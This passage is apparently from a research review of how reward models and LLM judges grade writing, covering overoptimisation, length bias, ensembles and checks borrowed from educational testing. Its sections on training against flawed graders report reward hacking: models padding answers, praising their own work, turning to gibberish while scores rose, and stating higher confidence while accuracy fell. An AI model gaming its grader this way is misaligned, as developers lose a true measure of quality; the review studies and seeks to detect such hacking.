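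Reasoning had opposite effects in the two studies. On the Reddit stories, generative models that reasoned before choosing got 72%, six points less than those that chose without reasoning. The reasoning models had only learned to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations. Li and colleagues added a second stage of training that rewarded the model for correct verdicts, and this raised accuracy by about five points. Imitating explanations may teach a model to sound like a critic without improving its choices, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

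It is also unclear how well a grader trained on stories would do on anything else. Li and colleagues leave poetry and screenplays for later work. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) likewise trained its graders on creative writing and did not systematically test them on helpfulness, safety, maths or code.

### Is the grader wrong, or do readers disagree?

Some of the apparent errors in these tests may come from chance in which readers were asked. Suppose that two thirds of all readers would prefer story A to story B, and that the benchmark's label is the majority vote of three readers chosen at random. About 26% of the time, at least two of the three will prefer B. If every pair were like this, a grader that always picked the story most readers prefer would score only about 74%. If 80% of readers agreed on each pair, it would score about 90%.

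WritingPreferenceBench kept only pairs with a clear difference in scores, so its ceiling is probably higher. But the paper doesn't report how often a new reader would agree with the labels, and without that figure we can't tell how far a score of 65% is below that ceiling.

For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues had 10 to 13 people compare the stories that their reward model ranked highest and lowest out of 64 machine-written ones. The readers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41% of the time. These percentages don't show how often the model ranked the less popular story higher. It would be two pairs in five if the readers of each pair all agreed, but none if they split 57 to 41 on every pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, did no better than chance on these pairs, so the reward model, which was trained on stories, had at least learned something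 about readers' tastes that Claude had not.

Two other kinds of result do suggest that the grader is at fault. The first is accuracy below the level of guessing, because disagreement among readers can pull accuracy towards that level but not below it. The judges' 38% on Chinese promotional writing and one scalar model's 15% on Xia and colleagues' stories must therefore reflect a consistent difference between the graders and the annotators, or a flaw in the test. If they do differ, the annotators could be the ones with unusual taste. The second is a much better score by another grader on the same pairs. Training raised Llama's accuracy on the Reddit stories from 58% to 78%, so at least 20 points of its original shortfall were not due to disagreement among readers.

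### Judges in late 2026

The untrained judges in all these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Research from the second half of 2026 gives some idea of how reliable the newer judges are, but most of it doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar genres.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as judges of writing. Each model scored four revised texts for each of 200 writing prompts. Leaving out pairs that either model scored as a tie, both gave the higher score to the same text 77.9% of the time. That is fairly high for two models from different companies, but two judges can agree on a text that readers wouldn't prefer, and leaving out ties probably removes the pairs that are hardest to judge.

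*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training made their writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable stories as judges, which suggests that judges' taste for bland, predictable stories doesn't come from their own writing becoming more predictable. But when asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a simple competence check that the versions without this training had passed. Given scrambled text, some trained judges stopped telling the stories apart and kept choosing whichever was in the same position.

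*EnGRICH* (October 2026) guards against that last problem by showing its generative reward models each pair of Reddit stories in both orders. But the training data include stories from the same forum, so the evaluation tests the models on new stories in a genre they were trained on.

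## What happens when a language model is trained to please a flawed grader?

A benchmark tests a grader on a fixed set of texts, so the grader's flaws affect the results only as often as those texts happen to trigger them. Training a language model on the grader's scores shifts the texts being graded towards whatever scores well.

A coached student can try only a few tricks in an exam, but a model in training gets feedback on every answer it writes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for 200 rounds, with 16 answers to each of 32 requests per round, so the grader scored about 100,000 answers. Training made answers more likely if they scored above the average for their request. If answers with a pointless closing paragraph score slightly higher on average, the model will gradually write more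 of them, even though nobody looked for that weakness. Researchers call this reward hacking. Overoptimisation means raising the grader's score past the point where true quality rises with it.

### Picking the best of 16 texts

A small calculation shows how a fairly good grader can do harm in a new genre. Suppose that texts in the old genre vary in quality, q, and in length, L. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are also independent, so longer texts are no better or worse on average. The grader gives each text the score

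S = q + L

The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. Its correlation with quality is 1/1.41, or .71, which happens to match the correlation between Page's thirty proxes and the teachers' ratings.

Suppose a model writes 16 texts independently, and someone keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, and the score's standard deviation is 1.41, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Quality and length contribute equally to the variance of the score, so each accounts for half of that on average. The chosen text is therefore, on average, 1.25 standard deviations better and 1.25 standard deviations longer than a random one.

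In the new genre, which could be poetry, extra length does harm. True quality there is q − 1.5L, where q covers everything except length. The grader still scores q + L and picks the same kind of winner, whose expected true quality is

1.25 − 1.5 × 1.25 = −0.62

The chosen poem is worse than one picked at random. A longer search improves the result in the old genre but worsens it in the new one.

| Texts to choose from | Change in quality, old genre | Change in quality, new genre |
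|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.73 | −0.36 |
| 16 | +1.25 | −0.62 |
| 100 | +1.77 | −0.89 |
| 1,000 | +2.29 | −1.15 |

The harm depends on the 1.5, which is invented. If true quality is q − cL, picking the best of 16 changes it by (1 − c) × 1.25, so the grader still helps when c is below 1. The example also assumes that the model's texts vary in the same way in both genres and that every relationship is linear.

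Real texts won't behave so neatly, but the old-genre half of the example is reasonably realistic. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that optimising against a reward model works much like using noisy comparisons to choose among independent normal draws. They didn't test a change of genre.

### Why quality rises and then falls

Quality rises or falls steadily in the toy example, but in real training it often rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the shape of this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised against the smaller models while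 tracking the gold score.

They measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for an unchanged model and grows as its choice of texts moves away from the original. For picking the best of n texts, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 texts and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

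best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is how fast that benefit wears off, and both depend on the reward model. The first curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 point when d is 2 and is gone when d is 4. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who tracks only that score won't notice the fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 texts per request, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

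Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty when the model moves away from the original. This had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to texts that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that learned to reward length will keep doing so after more words have stopped helping. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models gave very long answers to questions that called for short ones. The toy example's change of genre is a sudden version of the same problem. Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall, because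 if the error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, choosing higher scores always raises expected quality, as in the toy example's old genre.

More preference data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. More comparisons also won't teach the reward model that length is bad in a poem if they all come from essays.

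Both studies use one reward model, the gold model, to judge smaller ones, so they can't detect mistakes that the gold model shares with the smaller models, or differences between the gold model and real readers.

### How much of the improvement was length?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues looked for the length problem in ordinary preference training. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (machine-made preferences between chat replies). To separate length from other improvements, they grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (tokens are words or pieces of words) and compared rewards within each band.

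They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. The win rates in the table are against the model before preference training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
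| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training a language model with a reward based only on answer length worked about as well as training it with a reward learned from tens of thousands of preferences. LLMs judged the answers and might have favored longer ones, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer on average than those from the model trained only for length. Training for length evidently changed something else, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that it made the models write more descriptively.

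The preference data were not especially biased towards length. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated .72 with length among answers to the same question. The researchers found that the reward models learned very little from most pairs and were strongly influenced by a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was usually preferred. These were small models from 2023, but length bias persists in newer ones.

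### Removing the reward for length

If the toy grader ignored length and scored only q, picking the best of 16 texts would raise quality by 1.77 in both genres. Correcting a real grader is harder because length and quality are related, so removing the effect of length can also remove some of the grader's ability to measure quality.

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training pairs in all three datasets so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one.

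| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before balancing | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length before | .72 | .55 | .67 |
| Correlation with length after | −.13 | −.09 | .62 |

Balancing removed the length bias on WebGPT, along with nearly everything else the reward model had learned. On RLCD, the bias remained. The best outcome was on Stack, where the trained model's answers became shorter than the original model's and still beat those from standard training 57% of the time.

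Developers can also leave the reward model alone and subtract points for length during training. When Singhal's team did this, training failed on two datasets because the reward stopped rising. A newer method, described in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), rescales each answer's reward according to its length relative to the other answers in its group. Standard training doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The rescaled reward kept it at 1,178 while raising the model's score on Arena-Hard, an automated chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 92.8. So length can be controlled without giving up the benefits of training, at least as an LLM judges them.

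But the optimiser may then exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence also rose from .80 to .84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from .56 to .41. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

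The researchers think the penalty shifted the training towards confident answers. This is plausible, because expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Shorter answers may also lower accuracy by leaving less room to work out a fact. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the damage.

A correction that looks right on average can also be wrong for particular tasks. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates the part of a finished reward model's scores that depends on length and removes it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chat requests, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from .32 to .04 when all the answers were pooled. Among answers to the same request, though, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers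 higher. On school maths problems, the correction strengthened the same four models' bias towards longer answers. Pooling hid these errors in both directions, as overall agreement hid the differences between German and Japanese speakers' essays.

Other results are similarly mixed. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method tested still left a correlation of .47 between reward and length, although some of that correlation may be legitimate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction to reward models already trained against length bias. The correction made no significant difference to two of them and raised the correlation from .37 to .44 in another.

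A length correction doesn't cure overoptimisation as a whole. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Quality still rose and then fell, and a length correction didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

Even a length-neutral grader would be wrong for some genres. In the toy example's new genre, shorter texts are better, so the ideal grader would score q − 1.5L. Picking the best of 16 texts with that grader would raise quality by 3.18, compared with 1.77 for the neutral grader.

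### Using several graders

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by taking the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. Ideally, a text that exploits one model's weakness won't get an inflated score from the others.

Extending the toy example shows when averaging graders helps. Suppose each grader's score is q + L plus its own random error, which has the same variance as quality. Picking the best of 16 texts with one such grader raises quality by 1.02 in the old genre and lowers it by 0.51 in the new one. Averaging four graders increases the gain to 1.18, but it also increases the loss to 0.59. This happens because averaging cancels some of the separate errors, so the ensemble selects more reliably for both quality and length.

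In experiments with real preference data, weaknesses shared by an ensemble's members also survived. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested some ensembles whose reward models differed only in their final training on preferences, and others whose models also differed in their earlier, general training. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't prevent several of the hacks the study examined. Coste and colleagues had earlier reported more optimistic results, but they used machine-generated preference labels. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which reviews these methods, also describes ensembles as helpful but insufficient.

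*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with LLM evaluators. A group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, and accuracy on school maths problems improved at first. With longer training, the group's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The fall was easy to see because maths problems, unlike stories, have an answer key.

### Models trained to write

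In creative writing, the type of reward model seems to affect how much a trained model pads its responses. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on mostly Chinese writing tasks. One learned from a scalar reward model, and the other from a generative reward model that compared two answers at a time. They measured the length of each response and of any needless explanation of how well the response met the request.

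| | Scalar reward | Generative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of self-explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score from the company's own test grader | 2.83 | 3.84 |

More than a fifth of the scalar-reward model's output praised or justified its own work, if the response length includes the self-explanation. Its answers also turned into largely unreadable gibberish early in training, yet it got the higher WritingBench score. WritingBench, which uses an LLM judge, therefore failed about as badly as e-rater did when it gave high scores to BABEL's nonsense essays.

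The scalar reward model was more accurate than the generative one on fixed pairs of creative texts, at 65% against 57%. The comparison doesn't show that generative reward models are safer in general, because Jia and colleagues also changed the training method. With the generative model, each answer earned +1 or −1 depending on whether it beat a randomly chosen answer from the same group. That change alone might have prevented some of the hacking, since an answer with an extremely high score earned no more than any other winner.

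Human evaluators did compare two other models from the project, both built from a version already trained on examples of good writing. Of 166 tasks, they called 120 ties, preferring the model with the generative reward on 28 and the one with the scalar reward on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained models to write stories and also found that an accurate judge was not always the best trainer. Some judges gave only a verdict on two stories, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge, trained on Reddit votes, labeled the training data for the smaller judges and later rated the trained story-writing models.

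The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often on fixed pairs of stories, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced a story writer with a higher peak rating. The average gap was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about two thirds on the usual scale. One reasoning judge trained a better writer when its accuracy was 79% than after further training raised its accuracy to 82%. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the model they were training.

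The advantage of verdict-only judges may not reflect what readers would prefer. No people rated the stories, and the reference judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it could share their biases. When a different LLM compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from verdict-only training 42 times, barely more than half.

The stories also became less varied as ratings rose. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line when the rating peaked. A reader who asked for ten stories would notice the repetition at once, but a judge that compares two at a time can't penalise it, because a decent opening looks decent in each comparison.

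Baldo and colleagues got a similar result with the scalar reward model that Fein's team had trained on Reddit stories, one of the more accurate graders of fiction. The scores it gave rose throughout training, but the story-writing model's score on a separate automated benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the request. The share of the writing model's private reasoning that mentioned the Reddit forum the prompts came from also grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored that reasoning.

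The remedy was to look for new tricks during training. Every five rounds, a second LLM read a sample of answers and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

They also tried the more obvious fix on a different task, counselling patients. They collected about 15,000 pairs that showed the tricks already found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, and the language model trained against it still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits. This is the best evidence here that fixing known weaknesses one at a time isn't enough, though LLMs rather than people judged the counselling.

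### From one genre to another

None of these studies trains a model on a grader's scores in one genre and then has people judge its writing in another, and perhaps no published study does. The closest ones stay within creative writing. In *RLMR* (2025), people rated 200 outputs, and a model trained only on a writing reward did worse on both content and instruction following than one whose reward also checked the request's explicit constraints.

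The missing study could take two forms. Researchers could use a reward model built from persuasive essays to train a model to write poems, as in the toy example. Or they could train the model only on persuasive essays and then ask it for poems, to see whether habits such as padding spread to a genre the grader never scored. Either way, readers would compare the poems with those the model wrote before training, without knowing which were which. If the grader rewards length and the readers don't, the first experiment should produce worse poems. The outcome of the second is harder to predict, because a model might learn to pad essays and still write short poems.

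## Which checks from educational testing work for reward models?

Testing organisations have to decide whether a scorer is good enough before any student's marks depend on it. Reward model developers make a similar decision before using one in training, and could borrow many of the same checks.

### How testing bodies approve a scorer

The guidelines in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) call for five kinds of evidence when a machine scores a high-stakes exam alongside human raters. The scorer's abilities should fit the purpose of the exam, and its scores should agree with human scores. Developers should also check how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalise across tasks and versions of the exam, and how they affect test takers as a whole and in subgroups.

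The framework's best-known limits concern agreement with human scores.

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human | At least .70 |
| Fall in QWK compared with two human raters | Less than .10 |
| Standardised difference between average machine and human scores | Less than .15 |

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the choice of .70 by noting that a machine with that correlation accounts for about half of the variance in scores (.70² = .49). A scorer needs to pass all three checks. The imaginary machine that adds a point to every essay passes the first but far exceeds the limit on the third. Texas applies versions of these limits to its state exam.

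ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) sets no single pass mark for automated scorers across all exams. Developers choose one based on how much the case for the scores depends on agreement with human raters, whether the machine replaces those raters or only checks them, and how much harm wrong scores could do. Everyone with an interest in the scorer should agree on the pass mark before the evaluation, so that nobody can pick one the scorer happens to meet.

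ETS also prefers a different measure of agreement. Human ratings contain errors, so even a perfect machine wouldn't always match them. ETS therefore compares the machine's score, M, with the "true score", T, which is the average of all the ratings that trained raters might give a text. Nobody can observe T, but researchers can estimate how closely M follows it if two people have scored some of the texts. The measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

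PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

It is 1 for a perfect machine and 0 for one that does no better than giving every text the average score. ETS suggests a minimum of .70 for most purposes, and about .95 for the machine's scores to be interchangeable with a person's.

An ETS case study of five short-answer prompts shows how these measures can differ.

| Prompt | QWK, two humans | QWK, machine and human | PRMSE |
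|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .85 | .50 | .28 |
| 2 | .59 | .63 | .68 |
| 3 | .55 | .60 | .66 |
| 4 | .53 | .56 | .59 |
| 5 | .85 | .86 | .82 |

On prompt 1, the human raters agreed well with each other but not with the machine. Reviewers also found the question's wording troublesome, and the testing programme stopped using the question for reported scores. On prompts 2 to 4, the machine agreed with a human slightly better than two humans agreed with each other, though its agreement looks low. But the case study later sets a minimum of .80 for a statistic closely related to PRMSE, and only prompt 5 reaches it. The 2023 paper by Casabianca and colleagues mentions an item on which the measures conflict even more sharply, with a QWK of .86 and almost no difference in average scores, but a PRMSE of only .25.

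Casabianca and colleagues, in their work on validity arguments, ask for further evidence when generative AI does the scoring, including a record of the prompts, proof that scores are stable, records of any fine-tuning, and a review of the reasoning the model writes before a score. An ordinary reward model has no prompt or written reasoning to review, but its developers could record who the annotators were, what instructions they had and which requests they judged. Written reasoning is also limited evidence, because a model can write a sensible explanation that isn't what produced the score.

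### A procedure for reward models

A developer would start by writing down what the scores are for. "Judging writing" is too vague to test, but "choosing the best of 16 short stories for adult readers" specifies the texts, the readers and the task. ETS also wants developers to list situations where people shouldn't use the scorer, and warns against generalising from a few tasks to all tasks.

By ETS's standards, a reward model that will train a language model should probably have to meet a high pass mark. Its network is hard to interpret, so most of the evidence for its scores has to come from agreement with people, and it replaces human readers almost entirely during training.

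The next step is to hold out whole genres. To test a grader on poetry, the developer would remove all poems from the training data, including song lyrics and limericks under other labels, and train a version on the rest. The developer would also hold out some topics from the remaining genres, because a drop in performance on poems is hard to interpret without knowing how much performance drops on other new material. If the reward model is finished and retraining is too expensive, the developer can still test it on each genre, but should say whether the training data included that genre.

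At least two people should independently judge every test pair, so that the developer can compare the grader with human agreement on the same texts. Suppose two annotators pick the same answer 70% of the time. If quality and errors follow normal distributions, this formula converts the rate of agreement, a, into a correlation between the underlying scores:

r = sin(180° × (a − 0.5))

The annotators' scores correlate at sin(36°), or .59. The same formula gives the grader's correlation with one annotator. If the errors are independent, squaring the grader's correlation and dividing by .59 gives its squared correlation with the average annotator's opinion. ETS recommends this statistic in place of PRMSE when the scale of the scores doesn't matter, and for rewards it usually doesn't.

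| Grader's agreement with one annotator | Squared correlation with average opinion |
|---|---|
| 65% | .35 |
| 70% | .59 |
| 72% | .69 |
| 75% | .85 |
| 77% | .96 |
| 78% (the maximum) | 1.00 |

In this example, fewer than five percentage points separate ETS's minimum from a grader that could replace a person. If a genre has 200 test pairs and the grader scores 75%, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the test is too imprecise to distinguish a barely acceptable grader from an excellent one. With 1,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points. These margins assume that each pair comes from a different request. The grader tends to get pairs from the same request right or wrong together, so the developer should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole requests.

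A reward model can agree closely with readers on ordinary pairs of texts while relying on length or vocabulary. To test for this, writers could make several versions of each text by padding it, cutting it, or using rarer or plainer words. Readers would compare each version with the original without knowing which is which, and the developer would test the model on the changes that don't affect readers' preferences. This requires many readers, because an even split among 40 people is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

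The developer can then measure how much each change moves the reward. Rewards have no fixed scale, so the result should be reported in standard deviations of the rewards for ordinary answers to the same request. It also helps to pad the worse answer in a pair and count how often this changes the grader's verdict. Each genre needs its own test, even with a length-corrected reward, because padding that readers barely notice in a report may ruin a poem.

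Finally, some texts should go to people. The Texas Education Agency reports that in the state's spring 2024 exams, about 10% of all answers went to human scorers at random. Another 2% went to them because of features such as words that rarely appear in the training essays, or a suspiciously high score for a very short text. A further 16% went to them because of low confidence values. A statistical model calculates these values by predicting, from the scoring engine's outputs, whether the engine's score will match the human one. The engine agreed poorly with people on the answers this model flagged, so the model seems to work.

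A reward model could have a similar confidence check, but a check built on essays may assign high confidence to wrong scores for poems, just as the BABEL detector may miss other kinds of nonsense. The random sample is essential because it can reveal problems that no detector was built to find.

Human review is also expensive and slow. If a developer sent people 28% of the answers, as Texas did, they would have to read 28,000 answers in a training run of 100,000, and training can't pause for that. The developer could instead leave flagged answers out of the next update and have people read a small sample of them.

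### Do intermediate traits help with new criteria?

A grader that passes all these checks may still fail when the scoring criteria change. Teaching it a few basic qualities of writing that should matter under many rubrics might help. *When Rubrics Change* tested this idea in July 2026 on 500 argumentative essays from PERSUADE. People had scored every essay from 0 to 4 on six critical-thinking rubrics, which covered skills such as answering counterarguments and avoiding logical fallacies.

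The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on four rubrics at a time and tested it on the other two, using essays it hadn't seen. They also had GPT-4.1 rate each essay on six traits, such as how explicit its main claim is and how clearly the evidence supports it. Some versions of the small model received these ratings along with the essay, and others learned to produce them along with the score. Two of the four versions also included a short written observation about each trait.

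The main measure was macro F1, which is 1 for perfect scoring and gives rare scores as much weight as common ones.

| Model | Macro F1 | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned without traits | .353 | 40% |
| Trait ratings as input | .367 | 41% |
| Trait ratings and observations as input | .341 | 38% |
| Trait ratings as output | .403 | 44% |
| Trait ratings and observations as output | .329 | 39% |
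| GPT-5, no fine-tuning | .450 | 53% |

The best setup raised macro F1 by .05, a gain that would be unlikely by chance (p = .006) even after accounting for the four setups the researchers tried. But both setups with written observations did worse than using no traits, so adding traits could have made the scorer worse. The researchers suspect that the longer explanations varied too much to provide a consistent signal. Without any training on the task, GPT-5 did better than all of these versions, although its scores were still wrong almost half the time.

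Additional human scores helped the small model more than traits did. When its training data included human scores for the test essays on the other four rubrics, macro F1 reached .431 without traits and .433 with the best trait setup.

The gain from traits may also overstate how well they carry over. One trait, how much an essay considers other viewpoints, closely matches the rubric on counterarguments. When the researchers held out that rubric, the model could still learn something similar from GPT-4.1's trait ratings, which nobody had checked. All the essays were also arguments. A story usually has no main claim or evidence for one, so a grader of fiction would need different traits.

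### A harsh grader may do no harm

Some checks from educational testing matter less for reward models. A fixed penalty on every answer can make a student fail an exam, but it cancels out when a grader compares two answers to the same request. It also cancels out when training rewards an answer for scoring above the average for its request, because the penalty lowers that average by the same amount. In these cases, neither the limit on differences in average score nor recalibrating the grader on anchor essays would make a difference.

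Harshness matters again when a developer compares scores across requests. Suppose a developer has 1,000 letters and 1,000 poems of equal quality and wants to keep the best for a training set. The rewards in each genre are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the grader is one point harsher on poems. If the letters average 0 and the developer keeps everything above 1, they will keep about 159 letters and 23 poems. The grader could be equally good at ranking texts in both genres, so a test on pairs within each genre would not reveal the problem.

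The penalty also has to be the same for both answers to cancel. It isn't the same if one version of an LLM judge scores answer A and a harsher version scores answer B, or if the grader gives verse lower scores and only one of two answers to "write something for my sister's wedding" is a poem.

### Preferences without a rubric

Essay raters usually work from a rubric, but people who compare chatbot answers often have only brief instructions or their own taste. This makes it harder to say what a reward model's score should measure. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* says that human raters are supposed to connect features of a response directly to the scoring rules, while a machine finds whichever features best reproduce the human scores. If the raters had no scoring rules, developers have none to check those features against.

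Unclear criteria also make the data noisier. ACT (2023), an American testing organisation with its own essay scorer, warns that unclear rubrics make it hard to train a reliable model. ETS has found that when human raters' QWK is below .60, scorers trained on their ratings are nearly always too inaccurate to use. Two annotators who agree on 70% of pairs have a correlation of .59, which is close to that threshold if we treat the correlation as comparable to a QWK.

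Raters can disagree about preferences without anyone being wrong. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer plain stories and the other 40% always prefer ornate ones. Two random readers will agree only 52% of the time (.6² + .4²). If we assume each story has a true score, the minority's taste counts as noise around the average opinion. Better training for raters would not fix this disagreement unless it taught the minority to ignore their own preferences.

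Developers could write a rubric for the intended use and have some annotators use it to judge the same pairs again. If agreement rises, at least some of the original disagreement probably came from unclear criteria. If two groups still consistently disagree, developers have to either decide whose preferences the reward model should represent or give the model information about the reader.

### Texts that change during training

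Testing organisations also have to deal with texts that change. Texas first builds its scoring models on answers from earlier tests. During the exam period, people score a random 10% of the first new answers, and the state's contractor retrains the models on these and rescores everything. A developer could likewise pause training, have people judge a random sample of the language model's latest answers, and update the reward model with their judgments.

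This year's pupils probably write much like last year's, whereas a language model in training keeps moving towards whatever its grader rewards. ETS recommends routinely watching for unusual changes in the share of high or low scores, but this check is much less useful in training. A sudden surge in top marks is a reason to investigate an exam, but rewards are meant to rise during training, so a surge there gives no such warning.

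Before training, a developer can at least test the grader under some selection pressure by having it pick the best of 16 answers to each request. Readers then compare its choice with a random answer from the same 16. Ordinary agreement figures can't replace this test. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, cites work by Eddie Landesberg showing that a judge's overall agreement with people can mislead about how well it picks the best of several answers.

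At fixed intervals during training, readers would make similar comparisons between new answers and earlier ones. With 400 comparisons, each on a different request, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed for a while.

### Statistics that describe the texts instead of the grader

Zhu's own experiment, published in September 2026, shows that some statistics from educational testing provide little information about an LLM judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short answers to science questions, each against a list of ten claims. Zhu had built the answers from those claims, so the correct verdicts were known. Haiku gave usable output for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the claims, nearly always because it marked a missing claim as present.

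Zhu then calculated three statistics that can be calculated without knowing the correct verdicts. KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. The dependability index, from generalizability theory, here takes account of a pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often pass-or-fail decisions are right, but it treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set. The table gives the results for a pass mark of five claims, with the judge's actual accuracy for comparison.

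| Statistic | Haiku | A scorer with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .522 | .523 |
| Dependability index | .600 | .543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .812 | .781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions | .928 | 1.000 |

A perfect scorer would get almost the same KR-20 as Haiku and do worse on the next two statistics. The near tie on KR-20 is partly a coincidence, since Haiku's would have been about .47 if its errors had been spread independently over the answers. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Haiku's KR-20 of .52 therefore mostly reflects the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability.

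The exact figures come from one judge and artificial answers to 13 questions, so they may not apply elsewhere. Haiku's actual accuracy of 93% also excludes the 30 answers with unusable output, and counting those as errors lowers it to 80%. But the underlying problem is well established in educational testing and doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

Researchers can't learn about the judge itself without correct verdicts or some variation in how it judges. Zhu suggests scoring the same texts with several wordings of the instructions. Three wordings would be enough to detect a large effect on average, but the results of single studies varied widely in simulations.

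Williamson and colleagues' criteria compare machine scores with human scores, so they avoid the main fault of these three statistics, but they still depend on how much the texts vary in quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 in a set of essays and 0.5 in a set of poems. In both genres, the machine grader and two human readers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

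| | Essays | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between grader and one reader | .80 | .50 |
| Correlation between two readers | .80 | .50 |
| Grader and reader prefer the same text in a pair | 80% | 67% |
| Grader's squared correlation with average opinion | .80 | .50 |

The grader meets ETS's minimum of .70 on essays but not on poems, although its errors are the same size in both. The low figure is a good reason to expect the grader to be less useful for choosing among these particular poems, but it isn't evidence that the grader scores poetry less accurately than essays.

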